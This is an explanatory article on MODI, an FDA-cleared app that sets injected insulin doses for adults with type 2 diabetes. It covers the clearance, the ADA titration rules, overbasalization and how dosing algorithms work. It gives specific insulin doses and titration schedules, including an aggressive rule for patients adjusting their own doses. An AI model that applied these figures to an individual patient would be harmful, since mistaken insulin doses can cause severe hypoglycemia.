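# MODI: the FDA-cleared app that adjusts insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes who inject

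## What the FDA cleared, and for whom

On 28 September 2026 DreaMed Diabetes, a software company in Petah Tikva, Israel, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared MODI, a prescription phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. The app takes readings from a glucose sensor on the patient's skin, calculates whether the current insulin doses are too high or too low, and sends changed doses to the patient's phone without a doctor or nurse approving each change. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance*, a physician doesn't have to configure the initial settings either.

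The FDA gave DreaMed's MODI a 510(k) clearance, which it grants when a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The clearance includes an indication, which states the patients and purpose for which the company may market the device. According to Fred Pennic (2026), in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*, the indication is for adults 18 and older with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin, with or without rapid-acting insulin at meals. This covers people who inject once a day as well as those who inject four times. It excludes children, people with type 1 diabetes and people on insulin pumps. Read literally, it also excludes people with type 2 diabetes who have not yet started insulin.

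Six months earlier, in a release of 13 March, DreaMed (2026) described MODI, which was then investigational and not for sale, as a product for adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Pennic explains why the clearance covers only type 2. DreaMed may have applied for type 2 alone, or the FDA may have been willing to clear only that. The company does not seem to have given up on the wider use, since its current trial of MODI is enrolling people with either type (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes*).

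In its September release, DreaMed (2026) also called MODI the first FDA-cleared product to optimize insulin dosing automatically from glucose-monitoring data for people with type 2 diabetes on either kind of regimen. The claim depends on its qualifiers, because the d-Nav app was already sending doses directly to patients seven years earlier (Caffrey, 2019, *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service*).

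### Why people with type 2 diabetes inject insulin

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose out of the blood into muscle and fat, and keeps the liver from releasing more. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds weakly to insulin and the pancreas cannot make enough to compensate, so glucose builds up in the blood. Many people control it for years with diet, tablets or other drugs. DBusiness' *Sugar Bye* explains that people with type 2 diabetes gradually make less of their own insulin, and that some eventually have to inject it. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the insulin-producing cells, so people generally need insulin from diagnosis onwards.

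A healthy pancreas releases a steady trickle of insulin and a burst at each meal. Two types of injected insulin imitate these patterns. Patients usually inject long-acting basal insulin once a day to hold glucose steady overnight and between meals. They inject rapid-acting bolus insulin for a meal or to bring down a high reading. Some people with type 2 diabetes need only basal insulin. Others take both, typically one basal injection and three bolus injections at meals, a regimen called multiple daily injections (MDI).

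Insulin doses are measured in units, a standard measure of insulin's strength. The page for *Assessment of a Decision Support System for Adults with Type 1 Diabetes* gives the average daily total in type 1 diabetes as 0.5 to 0.7 units per kilogram of body weight, with 40 to 50% of it as basal insulin. At that rate, a person weighing 80 kilograms would take 40 to 56 units a day. Insulin resistance raises the requirement, and needs vary very widely in type 2 diabetes. The MODI trial accepts people taking up to 128 units of basal insulin a day. Because weight alone can't determine the right dose, clinicians find it by titration, changing the dose in steps until glucose reaches its target without going too low.

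Insulin differs from most drugs people take at home because it can push glucose too low. Hypoglycemia means glucose below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), and it causes shaking, sweating and hunger. Below 54 mg/dL, it is clinically significant and begins to impair thinking and coordination. It is severe at any glucose level if the person needs someone else's help to recover, and severe hypoglycemia can lead to a seizure, unconsciousness or, rarely, death. All of this can happen within hours of an injection. Rapid-acting insulin acts mostly in the first few hours, and basal insulin works for a day or longer. Neither can be removed once injected, so the patient can only eat sugar and wait.

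Too little insulin usually does its harm slowly. Persistently high glucose damages the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys, injures nerves and raises the risk of heart attack and stroke, over years in which the person may feel perfectly well. A serious shortage of insulin can, however, cause a metabolic emergency within days. For most adults with type 2 diabetes, an app that sets a dose too high can put them in an ambulance that night, while one that sets it too low leaves them roughly where they were. Doses that are too low are much harder to detect because they cause no sudden change.

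### Measuring glucose

Two measurements run through everything written about MODI. The older is HbA1c, a blood test. Glucose sticks to hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and since those cells live for about three months, the percentage of hemoglobin with glucose attached reflects average glucose over roughly that period. A standard formula converts one into the other:

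average glucose in mg/dL = 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7

An HbA1c of 7% corresponds to an average blood glucose of about 154 mg/dL, and 8% to about 183. Because the test gives only an average, a person who stays at 154 all day can have the same HbA1c as one who swings between 50 and 260, but only the second is in danger of fainting from low blood sugar while driving.

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) shows swings in glucose. The patient wears a small sensor on the skin, with a filament reaching just underneath, that estimates glucose every few minutes from the fluid between the cells. The FDA describes the kind of CGM made to work with other devices as a system that measures glucose automatically and transmits the values reliably and securely to digital equipment. A sensor that reports every five minutes provides 288 values a day, compared with the handful a person gets from finger pricks.

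Time in range is the share of glucose readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. The usual goal for adults is at least 70%, or just under 17 hours a day. Time below 70 and time below 54 need to be checked separately, because time in range can improve even as a patient spends more time low, if time above 180 falls by more.

### What the app does

After a clinician prescribes MODI, the patient wears a CGM and logs insulin injections on the phone. According to Pennic, the software uses the sensor data and logged doses to calculate specific dose changes in units, which appear in the app. The patient then injects according to the new plan.

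The dose log matters as much as the sensor. A CGM can show that glucose was 210 mg/dL at six in the morning, but not whether the bedtime dose was too small or the patient fell asleep without taking it. A larger dose makes sense if the last one was too small, but if the patient missed it, a larger dose would be a mistake because it could give them too much insulin the next time they take it.

MODI produces a standing plan, a set of doses to use until the next change. For someone on basal insulin alone, the plan is a single number. For someone on MDI, it has several, and the trial protocol on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives an idea of their form. Participants take either a set dose for each of breakfast, lunch and dinner, or a set dose for each of three meal sizes: small, normal and large. Patients who dose either way do not have to count carbohydrates. Suppose a patient takes 24 units of basal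 insulin at night and 6, 8 and 10 units at breakfast, lunch and dinner. If glucose runs high every evening after dinner but is fine otherwise, a sensible revision would raise only the dinner dose.

Pennic calls these recommendations "autonomous" in the narrow sense that the software sends the patient a new dose without a clinician approving it. The patient still dials the dose on a pen and injects it, and can decline to. In automated insulin delivery, by contrast, a pump, a CGM and an algorithm together deliver insulin without the user acting on each dose. Adults with type 2 diabetes already have that option too. Before MODI, the FDA had extended the clearance of SmartAdjust, a dosing algorithm from the pump maker Insulet, from type 1 diabetes to adults with type 2.

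DreaMed's earlier software, endo.digital, analyzes a patient's data and suggests treatment changes to a physician, who can approve, reject or change them before the patient sees anything, according to Innolitics's summary of the FDA filing. Patients recorded their glucose, insulin, meals and exercise in their own app, Diary. According to AccessGUDID's *Diary Mobile App*, an entry in the US government's device database, Diary shows a treatment plan that the healthcare provider has approved. MODI removes that approval step, so the patient is the only person who sees a new dose before it is injected, and a patient is much less likely than an endocrinologist to notice an unusual dose.

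### How many people inject

The company bases its case for MODI on two figures that The Jerusalem Post reported without a source: about 85% of insulin users in the United States inject rather than use a pump, and more than eight million Americans inject insulin every day. Pennic also gives the 85% figure, but as a share of all insulin users, and doesn't name a country.

Together, the figures imply that about 9.4 million people in the United States use insulin, about 1.4 million of them with pumps. The coverage cites no independent count for either number. The eight million who inject evidently include people with type 1 diabetes, whom the clearance does not cover. The American Hospital Association's *UC Davis Children's Hospital’s AI-powered solution for type 1 diabetes management* puts the number of Americans with type 1 at about two million, including more than 300,000 children and adolescents.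 If all of them injected, about six million of the eight million would have type 2. If instead every pump user had type 1, about 7.4 million would. By DreaMed's total, then, roughly 6 to 7.4 million people have type 2 diabetes and inject insulin.

That is still a very large group, but it overstates how many people can use MODI, because a user needs a CGM, a suitable phone and a type of insulin that the app supports. The clearance therefore brings automated dosing to only some of "the 85% of insulin users" who inject, not to all of them, as Pennic writes. Nobody has published how many people that is.

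### The company and the name

DreaMed grew out of an attempt to build an artificial pancreas, an early name for automated insulin delivery. Eran Atlas, an engineer who is now the chief executive, told TechRound that Moshe Phillip telephoned him and asked him to help put together a team. Phillip directs the endocrinology and diabetes institute at Schneider Children's Medical Center in Petah Tikva. He is DreaMed's chief science officer, according to NoCamels, and kept the hospital post. The company separated from Schneider in 2014.

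Jasmine Pennic (2018), in *DreaMed Diabetes Granted FDA Approval for Personalized Diabetes Decision Support Solution*, reported that DreaMed had licensed GlucoSitter, its artificial pancreas algorithm, to Medtronic, one of the largest makers of insulin pumps. Atlas says the technology is now part of Medtronic's 780G system. Also in 2018, DreaMed received its first FDA authorization for software that advises clinicians. OurCrowd, an investment firm that holds a stake in DreaMed, later announced the fifth, which extended endo.digital to patients who take fixed doses at meals. DreaMed therefore had long experience developing insulin algorithms and taking them through the FDA before MODI, but its earlier algorithms had either controlled pumps or advised professionals.

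Fred Pennic puts the company's total funding at more than $35.5 million, which is modest for a medical device company of its age. About $23 million came from research grants and $12.5 million from equity investors, including Medtronic, eHealth Ventures, SIBF and OurCrowd.

The move to patients follows from a complaint the founders have made for years. StartUp Health's *DreaMed Simplifies Diabetes Care via AI-Driven Recommendations* (2023) describes how Phillip saw device makers collect more and more glucose data while the doctors who received it sent patients back to endocrinologists, who are in short supply. Atlas made the same point in September, telling The Jerusalem Post that patients can track glucose continuously while their insulin treatment changes only every few months. Software that advises doctors shortens the time a doctor needs for each patient, but it does not help a patient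 whose next appointment is months away.

The app is named after Mordechai "Modi" Amir, a 67-year-old technology enthusiast from Kibbutz Kfar Aza who was killed in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Next October, an Israeli initiative that pairs startups with people who died in the attacks and the fighting, introduced DreaMed to the Amir family. With the family's blessing, the company registered the product with the FDA under his name.

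### Dates, price and sensors

The Jerusalem Post's account of the announcement omits the date of the FDA's decision, the date patients can get the app, its price, and the list of sensors it works with. The FDA must have cleared the app on or before 28 September, when the company announced the decision, although some accounts date the clearance to October.

The sensor list is probably the most pressing of these, since a patient who already wears one brand will want to know whether to switch. The FDA regulation for devices that advise on insulin adjustments, as reproduced by LegalFix, requires the labeling to identify compatible insulin formulations and describe the specifications of compatible monitors and pumps. If the FDA placed MODI in that category, its instructions for use must include this information, and a clinician should read them before prescribing the app.

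Until then, the best clues come from the ongoing trial. Participants wear Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor and agree to use no other personal CGM. They record insulin, meals and daily activities in the Diary app, which they run on a phone with iOS 17 or Android 10 or later, and they need an internet connection that allows at least one upload a day. They take one basal injection a day and use only insulins named in MODI's instructions. The trial excludes anyone who has recently used premixed insulin or NPH, an older intermediate-acting type. If the commercial product has the same restriction, it will affect patients who use those insulins for their low price.

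The trial's entry criteria differ from the clearance. They are broader in admitting people with type 1 diabetes and people with type 2 who are about to start basal insulin, but narrower in excluding people over 80, since the indication that Pennic reports has no upper age limit. The trial is also unfinished. WhichTrial, which republishes registry entries, lists a start in May 2026 and an expected end in January 2027, about four months after DreaMed announced the clearance.

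## How insulin doses are adjusted by hand

MODI automates a job that clinicians and patients can already do with a glucose meter and a short written rule. In the United States, the usual starting point is the Standards of Care, which the American Diabetes Association (ADA) revises every year. The current edition came out with the January 2026 issue of *Diabetes Care*. Most of the numbers below come from the ADA's flow chart for injected treatment, as reproduced in *Standards of Care in Diabetes* (2026), a slide deck from the insulin maker Novo Nordisk.

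Insulin is no longer the usual first injection. For most people, the ADA suggests considering a GLP-1 drug first. This class, which includes semaglutide, lowers both glucose and weight. Insulin takes priority if the person has symptoms of high glucose, an HbA1c above 10% or a glucose of 300 mg/dL or more, or might have type 1 diabetes. In October 2026 the ADA and the European Association for the Study of Diabetes (EASD) updated their joint consensus report. According to Gesund.at's *Typ-2-Diabetes ganzheitlich behandeln* (2026), the panel wants doctors to consider GLP-1 drugs and SGLT2 inhibitors, tablets that make the kidneys excrete glucose, much earlier and sometimes from diagnosis. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes these drugs as taking over from metformin, the traditional first tablet. Both accounts cover treatment before insulin, so the ADA's Standards remain the guide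 to insulin doses.

*Type 2 Diabetes* (Marrison, Bragg and Tran, 2026), a review for family doctors, reports that more than 29 million American adults have a type 2 diagnosis and estimates that up to 15% of them need insulin. That is about 4.4 million people, well below the 6 to 7.4 million that DreaMed's figures imply. Some of the gap may come from counting people who use insulin rather than people who need it, but MODI's market could be much smaller than the company's figures suggest.

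### Starting and raising basal insulin

The ADA's starting dose is 10 units of basal insulin a day, or 0.1 to 0.2 units per kilogram of body weight. For an 80-kilogram person, the weight-based dose is 8 to 16 units. Many people will need several times that, but nobody can predict who, so everyone starts low.

The clinician then sets a goal for fasting glucose, the reading on waking and before eating. *From guidelines to practice*, an Egyptian expert opinion on primary care, uses 80 to 130 mg/dL. Fasting glucose is the natural reading to use for adjusting doses because basal insulin is the main injected insulin still acting after a night without food. HbA1c changes too slowly for this purpose.

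The ADA's example of an evidence-based rule is to raise the dose by 2 units every three days until fasting glucose reaches the goal without hypoglycemia. The Egyptian panel recommends steps of 2 to 4 units, or 10 to 15%, once or twice a week. Marrison and colleagues allow changes as often as every two to three days. Raising the dose much faster is risky because each day's long-acting insulin overlaps with the next day's, and a new dose takes a few days to show its full effect. Someone who raised the dose every morning could add three or four increases before the first took full effect.

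After an episode of hypoglycemia, the ADA says to look for the cause and, if there is no clear one, to lower the dose by 10 to 20%. A skipped dinner, a long walk or an accidental double injection can cause a low reading even when the dose is right. Cutting the dose every time would leave the person's blood sugar too high on ordinary days.

Goals also vary from person to person. The ADA's HbA1c goal is below 7% for most adults but below 8% for older people with complex health problems. For this older group, it accepts 50% time in range instead of 70% and recommends keeping less than 1% of readings below 70 mg/dL instead of less than 4%. Anyone adjusting doses, by hand or with software, needs to know which goal applies before starting.

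### From 10 units to 42

In an illustrative case, a person starts at 10 units and turns out to need 42. If the dose rises by 2 units every three days, it reaches 42 on day 48, after 16 increases. If it rises by 4 units at each quarterly appointment instead, it takes eight increases over two years, and the dose is still only 26 units after the first year.

| Rule | Increases | Time from 10 to 42 units |
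|---|---|---|
| 4 units twice a week (fastest fixed step in *From guidelines to practice*) | 8 | 4 weeks |
| 2 units every 3 days (the ADA's example) | 16 | 48 days |
| 2 units once a week (slowest fixed step in *From guidelines to practice*) | 16 | 16 weeks |
| 4 units at each quarterly visit (illustrative) | 8 | 2 years |

The starting dose and the 48-day schedule match the ADA's chart. No one recommends the two-year schedule, which results when dose changes wait for appointments. The ADA asks clinicians to reassess treatment every three to six months, but that is a review of the whole treatment, and a clinic that changed insulin doses only at those reviews would be ignoring the titration rule on the same chart. A clinician could finish sooner by adding 10 units at a visit, but a larger increase is more dangerous when no one will check the dose again for three months.

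The schedule takes 48 days only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that on day 30, when the dose has reached 30 units, the person wakes with an unexplained low glucose of 64 mg/dL. A cut of 10 to 20% brings the dose down to between 24 and 27 units, and getting back to 30 takes two or three more steps, which delays the schedule by six to nine days. If the cut happens at a quarterly visit, regaining the lost units takes one or two more visits.

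### When to stop raising basal insulin

The fasting rule works only as long as basal insulin is what the person lacks. Someone might go to bed at 240 mg/dL after a large dinner and wake at 130. The fasting reading is on target, but only because the basal dose lowered glucose by 110 mg/dL overnight. If the same person eats lightly and goes to bed at 150, an equal fall would end at 40. The fall would probably be smaller from a lower start, but this person now depends on a large dinner to get through the night safely. According to *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem*, a review of connected pens, the ideal basal dose leaves glucose nearly unchanged between bedtime and morning.

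Clinicians call this overbasalization. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices of Family Medicine Residents Regarding Insulin Overbasalization* defines it as leaning on basal insulin to control high glucose without suitable mealtime doses, so that the basal dose keeps rising even after fasting glucose has reached its target. The ADA lists several warning signs:

- a large drop from bedtime to morning
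- a large difference between readings before and after meals
- hypoglycemia, whether or not the person notices it
- widely varying glucose

Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, adds a threshold in its summary of guideline advice, a basal dose above about 0.5 units per kilogram a day. A dose above that is a reason to look at the readings after meals before adding more. The examples on the ADA's 2026 chart do not include this threshold. In the worked example, 42 units exceeds it for anyone who weighs less than 84 kilograms. A 70-kilogram person would reach it at 35 units, on day 39 of the 48. A dose of 42 units may still be right, because some people with strong insulin resistance need far more.

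A patient who follows "add 2 units every three days" exactly will keep raising the dose past this point unless the clinician has also written down a maximum dose or a date to call.

### Adding mealtime insulin

If HbA1c is still too high once fasting glucose is on target, the excess comes mostly from meals. The ADA then suggests considering a GLP-1 drug for anyone not already taking one. The next step is a single dose of rapid-acting insulin, usually with the largest meal or the one that raises glucose most.

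Suppose the person on 42 units now wakes at 115 mg/dL but has an HbA1c of 7.8% because their glucose rises too high after dinner. The ADA's starting mealtime dose is 4 units or 10% of the basal dose, both about 4 units here. Because HbA1c is below 8%, the ADA also suggests considering lowering the basal dose by the same amount, to about 38 units. The dinner dose then rises by 1 to 2 units, or 10 to 15%, twice a week. Going from 4 units to 10 in steps of 1 to 2 units takes three to six increases, or about a week and a half to three weeks. After an unexplained episode of low glucose, the dose responsible comes down by 10 to 20%.

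If that is not enough, the person adds a second mealtime injection and then a third, which completes the move to MDI. HbA1c needs about three months to settle before each addition, so the progression can easily take most of a year even without delays. The ADA's chart also includes cheaper or simpler routes with NPH or premixed insulin.

### Why several doses are harder than one

With basal insulin alone, one reading a day determines whether to raise the dose, lower it or leave it unchanged. With four doses, those three choices give 81 possible combinations, and the readings do not clearly indicate which one to use.

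Suppose the patient from the earlier example, who takes 24 units at night and 6, 8 and 10 at meals, has a glucose of 220 mg/dL at bedtime. The dinner dose may be too small. Dinner may also have been bigger than usual, or the patient may have injected after eating instead of before, forgotten the injection, or had a snack at nine. If glucose is still 190 the next morning, the basal dose may be too low, or last night's high may never have come down. Raising the basal dose would improve the morning reading in either case, but in the second it would also start the overbasalization described above.

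A bedtime correction can also hide a wrong basal dose. A patient who sees a glucose of 220 at bedtime and injects a few units of rapid-acting insulin may wake at 120, which makes the basal dose look right. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* therefore favors excluding nights with a bedtime correction from the calculation. It adds that irregular late eating is also a problem, because insulin taken for the late meal is still active at bedtime. The doses also affect one another. More basal insulin lowers glucose before lunch as well as before breakfast, so raising the basal dose can make a breakfast dose that was right last week too large.

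Clinicians usually adjust insulin by getting the fasting reading right first, then changing one mealtime dose at a time and judging each dose by the glucose reading that follows it. This is slow, but if something goes wrong, they know which change caused it. It also takes at least four readings a day, at breakfast, lunch, dinner and bedtime, which is easier with a continuous glucose monitor (CGM). Low Wang (2026), in *Standards of Care in Diabetes*, cites guidance from American endocrinologists that highly recommends CGMs for adults with diabetes who are trying to reach their goals. Marrison and colleagues are more cautious, writing that a CGM may improve control and that doctors can consider one for people who need insulin. Even with a CGM, someone still has to match the readings to the injections and meals behind them, and dose-calculating software can help with this.

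### Why doses stay too low

*Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* states that most patients receive too little insulin to control their glucose, and attributes this to slow titration and fear of hypoglycemia, among other causes. The paper was written by a team that has built titration software, so they have some interest in the problem looking large.

Figures from a recent pump trial fit the claim. Bellini describes 307 adults with type 2 diabetes who were already using insulin when they enrolled. Their average HbA1c at the start was 8.1%, above the usual goal, and their average time in range was 57%, about three hours a day short of the usual goal. These figures show that people can be on insulin without taking enough of it. They don't show that titration had stalled, because people who join a pump trial may have diabetes that is unusually hard to control, and some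 would have had looser goals.

Clinical inertia is the failure to step up treatment in time. According to *Current treatment for diabetes*, patients' reluctance and clinicians' inertia often delay the start of insulin. Overbasalization can also be a form of clinical inertia, because adding 2 units to an existing injection is easier than starting mealtime insulin, which requires new teaching, new supplies and up to three more injections a day.

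Infrequent appointments account for part of the delay. The ADA's general cycle for reviewing diabetes treatment calls for a review at least once or twice a year. If the dose rose by 4 units at each half-yearly visit, the person in the example would need four years to reach 42 units.

Fear of hypoglycemia makes clinicians reluctant to raise the dose at those visits. A clinician who raises it and then doesn't see the patient for three months risks causing a severe low in that time, while the slower harm from leaving the dose alone is hard to trace to any one visit. Caution is therefore not irrational, but clinicians would have much less reason for it if someone checked the readings again in three days.

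Missed injections are harder to detect. If a person prescribed 42 units a night skips two nights out of seven, the average dose is 30 units a day. The clinic sees high readings and may raise the prescription to 50. If the person then starts getting every dose, perhaps because a relative or a hospital nurse is now giving the injections, the higher dose could cause dangerously low blood sugar.

Clinics also differ in how quickly they adjust doses. *The glucose management of gestational diabetes in the UK* surveyed hospitals about diabetes that appears in pregnancy, when there is little time to adjust insulin. For basal insulin, the most common limit was one change every three days, in 37% of hospitals; 28% allowed one every two days and 12% one a week. Taking the size of each change into account, the fastest rate was 4 units a day and the slowest was 0.3. At those rates, closing the same 32-unit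 gap would take 8 days in one hospital and 107 in another. The survey recorded hospitals' stated limits, not what patients did, and pregnancy is a special case. Still, a thirteenfold difference suggests that the speed of titration depends a good deal on where a person is treated.

### Patients who adjust their own dose

Patients can follow the ADA's basal rule without a clinician present. They measure their fasting glucose, compare it with a written target and add 2 units if it is too high. Researchers have used similar rules in trials of basal insulin for many years, often with patients adjusting their own doses, and those patients have generally done about as well as patients whose clinics set the dose.

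One rule in clinical use is considerably more aggressive than the ADA's. *Association between weight/body mass index and insulin dose requirements in gestational diabetes* describes a specialist antenatal clinic where women start on 14 units at night and adjust the dose themselves every day. They add 4 units after any fasting reading of 5.0 mmol/L (90 mg/dL) or more, reduce the dose if glucose falls below 4.0 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) with symptoms, and otherwise keep it the same. A woman whose fasting readings all stayed at 5.0 mmol/L or more would go from 14 units to 42 in a week. Copying this rule would be reckless for a 75-year-old with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease, who has different needs and no antenatal team close by. But the clinic used it as standard care, so patients can evidently be trusted to raise their own doses quickly when they have clear instructions and nearby help.

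Outside trials, such rules are used much less than they could be. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* attributes this to trial schemes being hard to apply in everyday practice. Patients have to measure their glucose every morning, remember when they last changed the dose, calculate the new one and trust that a higher dose is safe, usually without the staff that a trial provides. A paper rule also can't detect a missed injection, and it works poorly for MDI for the reasons above.

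Almost any method that changes the dose every few days, including a written rule on paper, will look impressive compared with quarterly visits. For people on basal insulin alone, MODI should therefore be compared with a written rule, using the same sensor and the same instructions for when to call, to see whether the app reaches the right dose faster or more safely. Written rules work less well for people on MDI, so an app has more room to improve on them.

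## How software turns glucose data into a new dose

When people adjust insulin by hand, especially with four doses a day, the hard part is working out which injection caused each high or low reading. Software does this by arithmetic on days or weeks of stored data. DreaMed's public filings list its algorithm's inputs and outputs, but not the calculation. Other groups have published their calculations, and the steps are similar enough to show what an app like MODI has to do.

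### Collecting enough data

The calculation needs a record of glucose, insulin and meals. The FDA (2021) clearance file for Advisor Pro, an earlier version of DreaMed's software for clinicians, lists readings from a CGM or a finger-prick meter, logs of insulin doses, and meal data. A CGM sends its readings automatically, but patients usually have to type in their insulin doses and meals.

The software must then check that it has enough data. The FDA requires developers of this type of device to tell it how long the software must collect data and how many data points it needs for an accurate recommendation, according to the rules reproduced in Innolitics' *endo.digital Platform* (2023). DreaMed changed its minimum requirement for blood glucose readings in the 2021 version, but the clearance file doesn't give the old or new figure.

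The software has to check each part of the day separately, because the total number of readings can be high enough even when an important period is missing. Suppose two weeks of five-minute readings are complete except for the hours from midnight to six. That leaves 3,024 of a possible 4,032 readings, or 75%, which passes the 70% that clinics commonly ask for. But the software would have almost no data for judging the basal dose.

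### Matching readings to doses

Next, the software divides the day into periods, each controlled mainly by one dose. For the patient who takes 24 units of basal insulin at night and 6, 8 and 10 units at meals, the hours from midnight to breakfast mostly reflect the basal dose, the hours from breakfast to lunch reflect the 6 units, and so on. Without logged mealtimes, the software would attribute readings from before a late Sunday lunch to the lunch dose.

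The software then has to reduce each period's data to a few usable numbers. *Continuous glucose monitoring versus fasting blood glucose basal insulin titration* shows one way to do this for basal insulin, drawing on 7,354 pairs of CGM and finger-prick readings from 68 people with type 2 diabetes. Its method takes the three lowest CGM values in the hour before the morning finger prick and uses the middle one. If those three values are 118, 121 and 124 mg/dL, the dose calculation uses 121. Using a value from the low end of the hour leads to slightly smaller doses than using the average would.

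This works less well when dinner is still affecting glucose in the early morning. El Fathi, Fabris and Breton (2022), in *Titration of Long-Acting Insulin Using Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Smart Insulin Pens*, tried to remove the effect of meals. Their algorithm, for type 1 diabetes, uses CGM data and pens that record each injection to fit a model of how insulin and food affect one person's glucose. It then calculates what the person's glucose curve would have been while fasting and searches for the basal dose that gives the best result on that curve. The patient doesn't need to record carbohydrates. In principle, a method like this can distinguish a basal dose that is too small from a dinner dose that is too small, which isn't possible with a single morning reading.

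### Choosing the dose and the size of the change

One high evening proves little, so the software looks for highs and lows that recur in the same period on several days. It then needs a rule for turning the pattern into units. The simplest is a fixed table, such as the 2026 *Titration algorithm for weekly adjustment of basal and bolus insulin dosage*:

| Average over the previous week | Level (mg/dL) | Change |
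|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | Above 130 | Basal dose up 20% |
| Fasting glucose | 80 to 130 | None |
| Fasting glucose | Below 80 | Basal dose down 20% |
| CGM reading two hours after meals | Above 180 | Carbohydrate ratio down 20% |
| CGM reading two hours after meals | 90 to 180 | None |
| CGM reading two hours after meals | Below 90 | Carbohydrate ratio up 20% |

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of rapid-acting insulin covers, so a lower ratio means more insulin. Cutting the ratio from 10 grams per unit to 8 raises the dose for a 60-gram meal from 6 units to 7.5, an increase of 25%. Raising it from 10 to 12 lowers the dose to 5 units, a cut of 17%. The table's symmetrical changes to the ratio therefore add mealtime insulin faster than they remove it.

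Its reliance on averages is a bigger weakness. Someone whose fasting glucose alternates between 60 and 220 mg/dL has an average of about 140 and would get 20% more basal insulin based on the table's figures alone, which would make the mornings at 60 more dangerous.

A more elaborate approach fits a model to each patient. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* describes an app for people with type 1 diabetes who inject. Once a week, its algorithm used the previous week's glucose, insulin and meal data to estimate the doses that would have worked best that week. "Bayesian" means that the algorithm starts with an estimate based on earlier evidence and updates it as new data come in. The output was one basal dose plus either fixed mealtime doses or carbohydrate ratios.

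The app blended those ideal doses with the previous week's doses, giving the new estimate more weight when the model fit the data well and the estimate was more certain. Suppose the current dinner dose is 8 units and the model's ideal is 12. The new dose would be 10 units if the two were weighted equally, or 9 if the new estimate got a quarter of the weight. A separate fixed rule made the recommendation less aggressive if glucose tended to run low after meals.

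### Sending the plan and waiting

Blending and a cap on how much a dose can change at once protect the patient from a bad estimate. Once a plan is within its limits, the app can send it. In the Bayesian trial, participants had to acknowledge a notification before the new doses appeared in their app settings.

The software must then allow time for the new dose to work. Fasting glucose takes three to five days to settle after a change in basal insulin, according to *Intermittent Control for Safe Long-Acting Insulin Intensification for Type 2 Diabetes* (El Fathi, Ganji and colleagues, 2023). An algorithm can wait for glucose to settle, as in the rules for adjusting doses by hand, or include the delay in its calculation.

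### What DreaMed's earlier algorithm recommends

For people who inject, Advisor Pro produced a daily plan with a basal dose and one of two methods for mealtime insulin. One was a sliding scale, a list of doses for different glucose levels. The other combined a carbohydrate ratio with a correction factor, the expected fall in glucose from one extra unit of insulin.

Suppose a patient has a ratio of 10 grams of carbohydrate per unit of insulin, a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit and a target of 120 mg/dL. If glucose is 200 before a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate, the patient needs 6 units for the food and 2 for the high reading, or 8 in total. A bolus calculator in DreaMed's Diary app could do this sum using the patient's current settings, which the algorithm revises after analyzing many injections.

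In 2023, DreaMed added two options for people who don't count carbohydrates. Innolitics lists them as Fixed Meal and Meal Estimation, both with a sliding scale to correct high readings. A fixed-meal plan might be 10 units at dinner, plus 2 more if glucose is above 200. The two mealtime methods in the MODI trial, where participants take set doses based on either the time of day or the size of the meal, seem to come from these options.

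The 2021 file also states that the algorithm works "without considering the full clinical status of a particular patient." It uses data on glucose, insulin and meals, but doesn't account for failing kidneys or a new steroid prescription, both of which can change how much insulin a person needs. With Advisor Pro, the doctor who reviewed the plan could take these into account.

DreaMed tested the algorithm by comparing its recommendations with those of 36 experts, using data from 17 people with type 1 diabetes and 15 with type 2. The algorithm agreed with the experts on the direction of each change about as well as the experts agreed with one another. This suggests that it usually picks the right dose to raise or lower. The test is weaker evidence about the size of the change, because if one adviser would raise a 10-unit dinner dose to 11 units and another would raise it to 16, they still agree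 on direction.

### What the trial records reveal about MODI

MODI's dose log is largely manual. In a trial record republished on the website Syfrah (2026), participants enter events in Diary by hand. In this trial, Diary also includes a bolus calculator and displays the plans MODI shares. The required daily upload gives the algorithm fairly recent readings.

The mealtime dosing method affects how quickly the algorithm can get enough data to adjust each dose. Someone who eats three meals a day and doses by time of day provides data on seven breakfasts, seven lunches and seven dinners a week. Someone who doses by meal size also logs 21 meals, but if only two are large, the algorithm gets data on the large-meal dose only twice a week. It would need either several weeks of data on that dose or a way to infer it from the doses for the other two meal sizes.

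An earlier trial by Rabin Medical Center and DreaMed allowed more precise mealtime dosing. According to Decentrialz's *Prospective Evaluation of a Dose Guidance System for People With Diabetes* (2025), the trial planned to enroll 45 people and tested software that gives dosing advice directly to patients. The software may well be a forerunner of MODI, though the record does not use that name. Participants on mealtime insulin could count carbohydrates or use fixed or estimated meals, and they had to be willing to use the bolus calculator. The current trial uses set doses, which give the algorithm less precise information about what people ate.

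The same record lists glargine, degludec and detemir as the basal insulins participants could use, including two products that combine basal insulin with a GLP-1 drug. These combinations complicate the calculation because raising the insulin dose also raises the dose of the GLP-1 drug. It is not clear from MODI's own trial record whether the app supports them, because that record refers only to the instructions for use.

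Neither the MODI trial records nor Pennic's account of the clearance gives the frequency of MODI's dose changes or their maximum size, probably the two numbers a prescriber would want first. Pennic writes that the algorithm adjusts treatment "dynamically between office visits," which could mean every few days or once a month. A daily upload doesn't show how often the dose changes either. Over the trial's 13 weeks, an app could change the basal dose about 13 times if it did so weekly, or about 30 times if it followed the ADA's three-day interval.

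The size of each dose change matters most for people on large doses. The trial's entry limits were 128 units of basal insulin a day and, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, 79 units for a single mealtime injection. For someone at the basal limit, a 10% increase is about 13 units and a 20% increase about 26. These limits might reflect the largest doses the software can handle, but the record doesn't explain them, and they don't show how much the software changes a dose at a time.

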